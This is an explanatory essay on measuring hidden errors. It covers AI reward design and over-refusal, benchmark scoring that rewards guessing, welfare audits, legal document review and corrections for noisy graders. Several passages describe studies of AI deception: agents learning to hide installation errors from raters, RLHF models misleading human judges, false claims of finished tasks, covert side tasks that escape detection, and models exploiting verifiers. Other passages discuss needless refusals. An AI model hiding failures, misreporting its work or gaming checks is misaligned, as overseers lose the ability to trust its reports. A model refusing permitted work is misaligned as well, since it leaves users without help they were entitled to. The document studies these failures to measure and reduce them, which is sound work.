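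OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, scores the answer. One grader rates how helpful the answer is, h, and another rates how well it follows the safety policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With made-up scores for the firework question, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
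|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Safety standards and where to find specifications | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal is now a poor answer even when it is safe, so the reward makes its unhelpfulness visible to the training algorithm.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training, one using a new method and the other an older one. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on other requests. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the new method's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the older method's 30 percent, with the rest tied. They rated 90 percent of the new method's answers safe, and 87 percent of the older method's.

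This is stronger evidence that refusals became more useful than that needless refusals became rarer. On a four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious requests, where declining was right, but only slightly for harmless ones. A hard refusal scores 1 on that scale and a response offering a concrete alternative scores up to 3, so the scale favours the behaviour that the new training rewards. GPT-5 answered the firework question by withholding the figures and suggesting standards to consult. If a licensed technician had asked, that answer would have been a needless partial refusal, yet it could still have earned a good reward.

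Other methods each target one of the two problems. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model on harmless prompts, using as the reward the average of a helpfulness score and a score from a model that judges whether the answer is a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses, so it does not correct mistakes about which requests to refuse.

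### Filters that are cautious on purpose

A product can block many requests even if its model refuses almost none. Anthropic puts separate classifiers around Fable to stop dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. It ran the refusal tests in the table without these classifiers, so the results do not count a harmless question as refused if the model would answer it but a classifier would block it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* also logs such blocks separately from refusals.

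When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is not an over-refusal rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false positives. Anthropic kept the restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

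The defence of such filters is that some harms are far worse than a refusal. Suppose that helping one person make a biological weapon is 10,000 times as bad as blocking one honest biologist. Under the threshold rule, the filter should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from someone making a weapon, and nearly everyone it blocks will be honest. A high rate of wrongful blocks therefore doesn't prove that the objective is misspecified.

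This is a good argument for giving wrongful blocks a small weight, but not zero weight. Anthropic evidently thought it could lift most of its biology blocks without losing the protection it wanted, so many of the earlier blocks probably added little safety. Starting with a strict filter may still have been sensible, because a developer can loosen a filter later but cannot take back a dangerous answer.

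Knowing who is asking can reduce both errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for access to Mythos. An honest researcher without such an organisation still gets the stricter version.

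OpenAI's reward formula does not express this kind of asymmetry by itself, because its lowest value is zero whether an answer is dangerous or merely useless. Suppose a full answer earns 1 for being perfectly helpful, unless the grader finds it severely unsafe, which has probability u and earns 0. A cautious alternative reliably earns 0.6. The full answer has the higher expected reward whenever 1 − u > 0.6, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the full answer whenever the risk of a severe violation is below 40 percent. A designer who thinks such a violation is thousands of times worse than an unhelpful answer needs a negative reward for it or a separate safeguard.

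### Why scoring rewards guesses

Many tests of factual knowledge give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to guess. A guess that has probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when p is tiny.

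Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)c,

which is above zero when p > c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set c / (1 + c) = t, which gives

c = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The threshold has the same form as the one for a bank that gains 1 from a good loan and loses c on a bad one.

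For example, suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the first still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks. Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Reward training with a verifier can also encourage guessing. GRPO gives a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same advantage, and a lucky guess a higher one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models that favour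 confident, fluent answers.

Wrong guesses are hard to classify as visible or invisible errors. A wrong answer is visible because a correct one would have earned a point, but the mistake of guessing instead of abstaining is invisible, because abstaining would also have earned nothing. An audit would not help, since the grader already knows the answer is wrong. The designer only has to score wrong answers below abstentions.

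Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to state the threshold t in their instructions and apply the matching penalty. They think adding a few tests for made-up facts would achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Stating the threshold matters because medical advice and a pub quiz call for different levels of caution, and unexplained scoring gives a model no indication of which level applies.

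Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to text will make errors even if the text contains none, so scoring does not explain where false statements originally come from. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong before any further training. They claim that scoring helps these errors persist through later training. That claim rests on the incentive and the survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the result.

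The choice of score can change which model looks better. Anthropic found that, on factual questions answered without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A count of correct answers would favour Mythos 5.1, but it scored slightly lower on Anthropic's net score, though the difference was within the margin of error.

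### Raters who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers or actions, and developers fit a reward to their choices. This works poorly if the raters cannot see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and not the full sequence of events s. The rater has a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the log by

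G_obs = Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

where G(s) is the true value of the events. The rater usually prefers the log with the higher G_obs. Training therefore favours behaviour that looks good on average, which may not be the behaviour that is best.

In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. It can skip a difficult package, or try to install it with error messages shown or hidden. A successful installation looks the same whether error messages are shown or hidden. An empty log can mean that the agent skipped the package or that it hid a failure.

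In this made-up example, the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −9, and skipping the installation 0. The rater's suspicion is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log is empty.

| Agent's choice | True average value | Value to a rater with 20% suspicion | Value to a rater with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
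| Skip the package | 0 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | −1.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The trusting rater teaches the agent to hide errors, which is the worst choice, while the more suspicious rater teaches it to show them. The lesson changes at 5/9, or about 56 percent, where an empty log looks as bad to the rater as an error message.

More suspicion is not always better. If the installation works only 10 percent of the time, skipping it is best, with a value of 0, compared with −3.9 for trying with errors shown. But a rater with 90 percent suspicion values an empty log at −8.1, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail to avoid looking as if it had hidden something.

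Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent does worse work so that the rater underestimates it less. Similarly, a student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to plan the next week.

They prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur when training settles on behaviour that looks best but is not best. The proof compares this behaviour with truly optimal behaviour that does not look best, and assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The behaviour that looks best has higher apparent value and lower true value than the optimal behaviour, so this difference must be larger.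 That requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

Their experiments used simulated raters and small installation tasks, but people make similar mistakes. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, people had all the evidence but too little time to check it properly.

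Developers can reduce this behaviour when they test for it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. However, the automated audit counts only the false claims it detects, and Anthropic says in the same system card that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what the rater could see and believed. The agent then behaved in the best way possible in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons by the rater could reveal how much they would value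 each kind of installation.

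## Detecting the errors that the record leaves out

When two different installations produce the same log, a rater who sees the log cannot tell which one took place. Anyone searching a training run's record for accepted errors faces the same limit. Moya and colleagues prove that a fuller record does not remove this limit, so finding these errors requires evidence from outside the record. A welfare office's own files have the same gap.

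### Two worlds with one record

The proof holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters and gradients at each step. It compares a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. With the same starting model, tasks, verifier and random choices, the first step produces the same answer, reward and update in both worlds. Every later step therefore also starts from the same point in both, so a monitor that reads only the record cannot tell the worlds apart.

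Knowing that errors exist does not reveal which answers are wrong. Suppose a verifier has accepted four programs, A, B, C and D, and an engineer learns that two are faulty. The faulty programs might be C and D, or they might be A and B. The record is the same in both cases, so a monitor that relies on it gives the programs the same labels in both. Every label that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a monitor that gets three right in the first gets only one right in the second. The chances of mislabelling a given answer in two such opposite cases add up to 1, so the chance is at least one half in one of them, even if the monitor guesses at random.

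Both results assume that the verifier and the standard of correctness stay fixed during training, and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Without the last assumption, detection is harder because some rejected answers may be correct. The results rule out only a guarantee that holds in every possible world. A monitor that flags very short programs might still do well on a particular task, but the record of rewards cannot show that it does.

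Outside knowledge helps detect these errors by ruling out some possibilities. If a problem has only one correct answer and the verifier has accepted two different ones, at least one is wrong. If engineers have good reason to think that a model can solve at most 40 percent of a set of tasks, and the verifier accepts 60 percent of its answers, at least a third of the accepted answers are wrong. The first method misses any mistake that all the model's answers share, and the second doesn't show which answers are wrong.

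Moya and colleagues also cite monitors that read a model's written reasoning or measure how much reasoning it needs to pass the check. The first kind can work if a model that exploits the verifier describes what it is doing, and the second if exploiting the verifier takes less reasoning than an honest attempt, but neither assumption can be confirmed from rewards alone.

### What the decisions alone can show

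Even without labels for the rejected cases, it is possible to put limits on the exclusion error. Suppose a welfare office accepts 70 of every 100 applicants, and an audit of its payments finds that 90 percent of those it accepted are eligible. It has then accepted 63 eligible people. If r of the 30 people it refused are also eligible, the exclusion error among applicants is

r / (63 + r).

The files are consistent with an exclusion error anywhere from zero, if none of the 30 people refused are eligible, to 30/93, or 32 percent, if all of them are.

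Further facts narrow the range. If at most half of the refused applicants can be eligible, the upper limit falls to 15/78, or 19 percent. If a separate source shows that 75 of the 100 applicants are eligible, even without identifying which ones, then 12 of the refused applicants must be eligible and the exclusion error is exactly 12/75, or 16 percent.

The range is wider when an office accepts fewer people. If it accepts 20 applicants and 18 of them are eligible, the upper limit is 80/98, or 82 percent. The range can also be useless for a training run. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with digits, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, so judging from the record alone, the share of correct answers could have been anywhere from zero to 99.4 percent. The true share was 2.2 percent.

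These limits cover only applicants. If another 40 eligible people never applied, the exclusion error in the last welfare example rises from 16 percent (12 of 75) to 45 percent (52 of 115).

### Auditing a random sample of refusals

Suppose that the office has refused 10,000 people. Auditors investigate 400 of them, chosen at random, and find that 48 refusals were wrong. The estimated error rate is 48/400, or 12 percent. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between random samples, is

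√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 points, each way, so the office has probably refused between 880 and 1,520 eligible people. If these 10,000 refusals are the 30 percent in the earlier example, the audit narrows the estimated range of the exclusion error from 0–32 percent to about 4–7 percent.

The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many cases the auditors investigate, and hardly at all on the number of refusals. A sample of 400 would be almost as informative if the office had refused a million people. To halve the margin of error, the auditors would need to investigate 1,600 cases.

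Auditors can concentrate on suspicious cases and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as they know each case's chance of selection. Suppose they audit 200 of 1,000 suspicious refusals and find 60 errors, then audit 200 of the other 9,000 and find 18. Each error counts as 5 in the first group and 45 in the second, so the estimate is 300 + 810 = 1,110 wrongful refusals, or 11 percent. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 78/400, or almost 20 percent. Moya and colleagues recommend the same weighting for audits of a model's accepted answers. They note that small chances of selection produce large weights and noisy estimates, and that the guarantee does not cover answers with no chance of selection.

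Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when wrongful refusals are rare. If auditors catch every wrongful refusal but also label 5 percent of correct refusals as wrongful, they will measure a wrongful refusal rate of 12 percent when the true rate is about 7 percent.

### Denied unemployment claims

The United States audits refusals of unemployment insurance in this way. Every week, states randomly sample denied claims, reaching at least 150 a year for each of three types of denial. Investigators check the facts with claimants, employers and others. These are the national results for the year to June 2023, from the Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*.

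| Reason for denial | Number of denials | Wrongful denials | Wrongful and still uncorrected | Claimants not interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 1.43 million | 11.3% (± 0.8) | 9.6% | 57% |
| How the job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% (± 0.7) | 9.4% | 49% |
| Other rules, such as being available for work | 3.30 million | 12.9% (± 0.7) | 10.8% | 43% |

These rates imply about 740,000 wrongful denials, although the same person can receive more than one. States had corrected only about one in six before the audit, on appeal or on their own initiative. An agency that measured its mistakes by those corrections would have missed most of them.

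The new fact-finding is essential. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a National Employment Law Project brief, reports that incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors in Georgia's denials for insufficient work or pay. An auditor who only reread the files would have missed these errors, because the decisions matched the recorded wages.

The audits still miss people who never claimed and those who gave up before the state made a formal decision. They also check only the type of issue the state based its denial on. If a state wrongly decides that a claimant was unavailable for work, the denial can count as wrongful even if the claimant had earned too little to qualify. The lack of claimant interviews is another weakness. The Department of Labor says investigators can usually reach a sound conclusion from records and other people, but claimants may know things that employers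 don't and that aren't in the files.

A sample large enough to estimate the national error rate can be too small to estimate a state's. In California, auditors had completed only 128 cases, so the estimated error rate of 36 percent for the third type of denial had a margin of 9 points. That estimate is precise enough to show that California did much worse than the country as a whole, but a modest improvement the following year could easily be due to chance.

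The audits measure wrongful denials, but the results carry little weight. Federal law requires programmes to report an improper payment rate below 10 percent. The Department of Labor calculates that rate, which was 14.41 percent in 2024, from audits of paid claims. The department puts no dollar value on wrongful denials, although O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that estimated the lost benefits at over 3 percent of all regular state benefits paid.

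### Poor households that nobody surveyed

An audit of refusals cannot find people whom the government never considered. Indonesia's Unified Database shows how large this group can be. The government uses this registry to select recipients for several programmes and meant it to cover the poorest 40 percent of households. Officials used the 2010 census to predict which households were poor and listed about 27 million to survey. After communities removed some households and added others, the government surveyed and registered about 25 million, then ranked them with a proxy means test. A poor household that was not surveyed got no score, so a better formula would not have helped it.

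Bah, Bazzi and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty*, checked the registry against an independent survey of 5,682 households in six districts. The survey recorded what each household spent, which the registry did not. They matched households to the registry by name and address, and enumerators and community leaders verified the matches. The registry contained 43 percent of the surveyed households. The poorest households had a little over a 60 percent chance of being listed, so more than a third of them could not be selected for any programme that used the registry.

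The independent survey also recorded the traits used in the proxy means test, so Bah and colleagues could calculate a score for every household and simulate what would happen if the government surveyed everyone but kept the number of recipients the same.

| Predicted result | Health fee waiver: registry | Health fee waiver: everyone surveyed | Cash transfer: registry | Cash transfer: everyone surveyed |
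|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% left out | 48% | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| Poorest 30% left out | 53% | 45% | 58% | 51% |
| Richest 40% included | 23% | 19% | 19% | 16% |

Surveying everyone reduces both errors, as expected when the number of places is fixed. By comparison, using savings data to remove better-off households from the registry reduced the share of the poorest tenth left out of the fee waiver by only about two percentage points.

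Bah and colleagues conclude that improving registration would do more good than improving the ranking. That holds for the improvements they tested, but the ranking still causes much of the exclusion. Even if everyone were surveyed, the formula would exclude a third of the poorest tenth from the fee waiver, although the programme had places for a third of all households in the sample. Some of this exclusion may reflect changes in spending between surveys. About half of the Indonesian households that were poor in 2009 were not poor in 2010, so a household can look wrongly excluded because it was surveyed in a bad month.

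The independent survey also suggested that the registry would cut the share of the richest 40 percent who received the fee waiver from 37 percent, under the older selection method, to 23 percent. But the share of the poorest 30 percent left out would rise from 45 to 53 percent because the programme would also shrink, and a leakage score would have hidden this rise. With the number of recipients held constant, the registry made fewer errors of both kinds than the older method.

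This method also misses some people and can misclassify others. The survey covered only households with a child under 16 or an expectant mother, so it missed older people living alone and childless couples. The six districts were not a random sample of the country. If the researchers failed to match two spellings of a name, they would have counted a registered household as missing and overstated exclusion. Household surveys also tend to miss people without a fixed home.

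### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over the relevant documents in a lawsuit. A company may hold millions of files, so lawyers label some of them and an algorithm learns from the labels to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, as Grossman and Cormack describe. Nobody reads most of the documents that the software rejects, so lawyers check a random sample of them to estimate what share is relevant. This share is called elusion, which *Review validation statistics*, a guide from the software company Relativity, describes as the "error rate of the discard pile".

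Elusion can be low even when the search has missed most of the relevant documents. Suppose that lawyers have found 6,000 relevant documents and the software has discarded 900,000 unread. A sample of 400 discarded documents contains 4 relevant ones, so elusion is 1 percent. But 1 percent of 900,000 is 9,000, so the search has found only 6,000 of about 15,000 relevant documents, a recall of 40 percent. Recall is one minus the exclusion error rate, whereas elusion divides by the number of rejections, as CAPER does in US food assistance.

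Estimates based on four documents are also very uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent, so recall could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal search, explains that estimating recall directly is burdensome when relevant documents are rare, because a random sample contains so few of them. The industry increasingly prefers elusion, partly because it is easier to estimate and interpret, but this example shows that an elusion rate that looks precise can be consistent with a wide range of recall.

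Sampling only the discard pile can also make recall look too high, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. It recommends sampling the documents that people have reviewed too. If reviewers had wrongly marked another 3,000 relevant documents irrelevant, those documents would not be in the discard pile, and recall in the example would be 33 percent instead of 40. Neither sample covers documents that the company never collected, such as messages on an employee's own phone.

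### Test sets with known answers

Developers can also create cases whose correct answers they already know. Moya and colleagues could measure the collapse because they had set the digit task and could compute every correct answer. Tests that check whether a model refuses harmless requests work the same way, since the developers already know that it should not refuse them.

Developers can use questions with known answers to test the verifier as well as the model. To estimate how often a mathematics checker rejects correct answers, a developer can give it correct answers in many different notations. To estimate how often a set of unit tests accepts wrong programs, the developer can run the tests on programs with known bugs. These estimates may soon become outdated because training changes the answers that the verifier has to judge. Developers can check current answers by auditing the log, as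 *TinyV* did when it re-marked 226,000 rejected answers.

A perfect score on a small test does not rule out errors. If a model refuses none of 250 harmless requests, the true refusal rate for requests of that kind could still be about 1.2 percent, or 12,000 in every million. This limit holds only if the 250 are a random sample of the requests that matter. Researchers usually write test prompts to be difficult or to cover particular topics, so the share a model refuses does not estimate how often it refuses real users.

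Test sets miss mistakes that their designers did not think of. A model may also have been trained on a public test, or may behave differently when it detects a test. Random audits of real use avoid the first problem and reduce the other two, but somebody has to work out the right answer to each sampled request.

### What precision costs

Good audits are expensive. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, report that reviewers examined 45,467 of the 22.2 million households on SNAP in FY2023. They put the cost of such reviews at about $100 million a year, a rough estimate based partly on USDA's figure of nine hours per case. That is around $2,000 a case, but only about 0.1 percent of the benefits SNAP pays.

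The results are precise for the country but much less so for individual states. The average standard error of a state's payment error rate is 1.1 percentage points, so a typical confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, but the error-rate bands that set a state's share of benefit costs are only 2 points wide between 6 and 10 percent. In Alaska, the standard error is 3.9 points and the interval is about 15 points wide.

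Illinois had a measured rate of 9.91 percent in FY2023, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If that was its true rate, a new sample would have had about a 51 percent chance of setting the state's share of benefit costs at 10 percent and a 46 percent chance of setting it at 15 percent. The new cost shares depend on the estimate alone. The older penalty system, which is still in force, allows for this uncertainty by penalising a state only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 105 percent of the national rate for two years in a row.

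Bauer and Schanzenbach argue that a state's share will therefore depend largely on luck. This is right for states near a boundary, because the reviews can't distinguish a rate of 9.9 percent from one of 10.1. But the reviews can distinguish well-run states from badly run ones. Five states had rates below 6 percent in every year from FY2022 to FY2025, which would be very unlikely if the rates were mostly noise.

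Halving the standard errors would take about four times as many reviews and cost about $400 million a year. Larger samples would not correct other faults. Reviewers cannot complete every case, so federal auditors have to estimate the missing results. If hard-to-reach households have unusual error rates, a larger sample could make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong. It also would not reveal anything about households that states turned away.

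Finding people outside the files can cost much less per household. In Indonesia, the registry survey cost about $2 a household because enumerators recorded only a few traits. Bah and colleagues estimate that surveying all the remaining households in their six districts would cost about 11 percent of the extra benefits that the poorest 30 percent would receive in a year. A survey this simple can add a missing family to the list, but it cannot establish the family's income, which a SNAP review tries to do.

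## Correcting the objective and the trained system

An audit may show that 12 percent of an office's refusals are wrong, but the office has little reason to change unless that figure affects its score. Likewise, the labels from an audit of a training run have no effect until somebody uses them to change the reward or the model. Any such change requires information that the original score left out, such as how bad a wrongful refusal is or which accepted answers are wrong. If that information is mistaken or out of date, the change may only shift the errors to cases that nobody checks.

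### Who decides how bad an exclusion is

A score that counts both errors needs a weight for each. Data can show how many eligible people a stricter rule would exclude and how many wrongful payments it would prevent, but not how many wrongful payments are worth making to avoid one exclusion. Estimates of later costs help only a little. Brookings notes that the 10,000 most expensive clients of New Zealand's social services are each expected to cost the state $500,000 or more over their lifetimes. That shows how expensive hardship can become, but these clients are not typical of refused families, and the figure covers only government spending.

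Brookings would have central government decide how much of each error society should tolerate and give these limits to the agency that selects recipients. An elected government answers to both taxpayers and applicants, so it is a better judge than an agency whose staff fear prosecution for leakage. But two limits don't specify how much worse one error is than the other, and they may conflict. In the example with a thousand applicants, accepting three groups meets limits of 30 percent on leakage and 20 percent on exclusion. If the government lowers the leakage limit to 20 percent, no choice meets both limits, because accepting only two groups excludes 36 percent of eligible people. The agency must then break one limit, probably the one with the smaller penalty.

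A ratio avoids this problem. If ministers say they would accept three wrongful payments to prevent one exclusion, the office should accept anyone whose chance of being eligible is above one in four. The office also needs a reason to follow the ratio. US food assistance used to give states a small incentive to avoid faulty refusals by paying bonuses to those with few. Developers of language models make a similar trade-off between dangerous answers and needless refusals, usually without publishing a ratio.

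If an office is scored on wrongful refusals, it can improve its score by discouraging people whose eligibility is doubtful from applying, since someone who never applies cannot be refused. To prevent this, the government has to measure exclusion by surveying the whole population, not just by sampling refusals.

### Accepting a few rejected cases at random

An audit is enough if an investigator can establish whether a refused applicant was eligible, but a lender can learn about the people it rejects only by lending to some of them.

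Suppose a lender would normally reject 2,000 applicants, 400 of whom would repay. It instead accepts each of them with a probability of 5 percent and gives every accepted case a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. On average it makes 100 of these loans, 20 borrowers repay, and the weighted estimate is 20 × 20 = 400. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is

√(400 × 0.95 / 0.05) = 87,

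so a single trial could easily suggest 250 or 550 good customers. Greater precision requires more bad loans.

| Chance of acceptance | Weight | Expected bad loans | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 16 | 199 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 87 |
| 10% | 10 | 160 | 60 |
| 20% | 5 | 320 | 40 |

The weights also make a refitted model less stable. If the lender combines 1,000 ordinary loans with 100 random ones that each count 20 times, the 1,100 records provide only about as much information as 220 equally weighted ones, by the usual approximation (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). A few unusual borrowers in the random group can noticeably change the model.

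The method of Jiang and colleagues explores without randomness by giving unfamiliar cases a larger bonus. They prove that it needs on the order of 1/e² cases to bring the average loss down to e. A learner that accepts everyone for a trial period and then fixes its rule needs on the order of 1/e³. For e = 0.1, these are 100 and 1,000 cases, ignoring constants. But under the bonus method some applicants have no chance of acceptance, so no weighting can make the accepted cases represent them. A lender that mainly wants to make better decisions may prefer the bonus method, but one that wants to know how many good customers it rejects needs to accept some applicants at random, and to keep doing so in the long run. The original apple-tasting method makes random acceptances rarer over time, so a lender using it may be slow to notice if the rejected population changes.

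The ethical objection to accepting applicants at random depends on whom a bad acceptance harms. In a welfare programme with spare money, it mainly harms taxpayers, and the ineligible family gains. If the number of places is fixed, a random acceptance takes a place from somebody with a stronger claim. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused, and a defendant whom a court releases at random may hurt someone who never agreed to the experiment. Applicants with identical records also get different answers by chance, which many people consider unfair. But without random acceptance, an organisation may wrongly refuse the same kind of people indefinitely, and future applicants gain from what it learns by accepting some at random. An organisation can reasonably exempt the most dangerous cases from the lottery, but it will then learn nothing about whether it is right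 to refuse them.

### Correcting the reward for a grader's error rates

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can adjust the reward instead of the grader. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such corrections. The one they call backward replaces the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / J,

where ρ⁺ is the false-acceptance rate, ρ⁻ is the false-rejection rate, and J is one minus their sum. For example, if ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, then J is 0.7. An accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The grader accepts 80 percent of correct answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, so their average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. On average, these are the rewards a perfect grader would give.

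The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate, because if the developer subtracts 1 − ρ⁻ from every reward, correct answers average zero and wrong ones average −J, so the rewards still favour correct answers. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the main grader rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10 percent of rejections was enough. When the grader wrongly rejected certain formats, the corrected model scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. The gains with real graders were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

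El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the same backward correction and point out that standard GRPO cancels it, because its own subtraction and division undo any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards. They therefore change the divisor, or use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the scores of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems when they used the second approach and reversed rewards at random.

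| Wrong answers accepted, correct answers rejected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – |
| 10%, 20% | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4 | 56.3 |

Another test used a real reward model that rejected 39 percent of correct answers. The correction raised a Llama model's score from 52.5 to 59.2. With a reward model for programming that accepted 53 percent of wrong answers, the gains were only 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

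To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training questions and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs. A grader may catch these planted mistakes more easily than a model's own. The number of labelled examples needed grows quickly as J falls. Under their bound, estimating J to within 20 percent of its value with 95 percent confidence takes about 880 correct and 880 wrong examples if J is 0.5, but nearly 22,000 of each if J is 0.1.

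The correction fails when the grader's errors depend on the answer. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and any wrong answer that contains "python", and a tenth of wrong answers contain that word. Then ρ⁺ is 0.1 and J is 0.9. The corrected reward is 1 for accepted answers and −0.11 for rejected ones. Wrong answers average zero, as the theory requires, but one containing "python" gets 1, the same as a correct answer. Updating the error rate doesn't help. If half of the wrong answers later contain the word, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5, which is still 1.

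The limitation is clearest in the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the developer uses one pair of error rates for every question, ρ⁺ cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This restores the strength of a weakened signal, which matters if a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, but it cannot change which answers in a group the training favours.

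Gupta and Joshi report that when the wrong answer keys matched mistakes the model tended to make, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Nobody had tested either correction on an error that a model can learn to exploit. A grader's errors on different answers to the same question can also be correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that existing corrections assume these errors are independent, and examines the assumption using 24,998 groups of eight answers. If a checker cannot read a certain notation and all the correct answers in a group use it, every answer in the group gets the same reward, which leaves no signal to strengthen.

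### Learning only from rejections

Negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, needs no error rates, but it does need a check whose rejections are nearly always right. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the check accepts c of them.
2. The algorithm does not reward the accepted answers, because many may be wrong.
3. It makes each rejected answer less probable, and pushes less hard once the answer is well below its original probability.
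4. It multiplies all these pushes by c/16, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer failed.

The loss for a rejected answer is

(2/β) · log(1 + e^(βΔ)),

where Δ is the change in the logarithm of the answer's probability since training began. The strength of the push is the slope of this loss with respect to Δ. With β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.24 when Δ reaches −20. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this means making each token about 2 percent less likely.

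The last step is there because rejecting an answer makes it less likely but doesn't identify a better one. If all 16 answers fail, making them less likely may just produce 16 different failures. If some pass, the probability taken from the failures is more likely to go to answers that could be right. The total push is the number of rejected answers times c/16, so it is 3 whether a group has 4 rejections or 12. Without the last step, a group of 16 failures would get the largest push.

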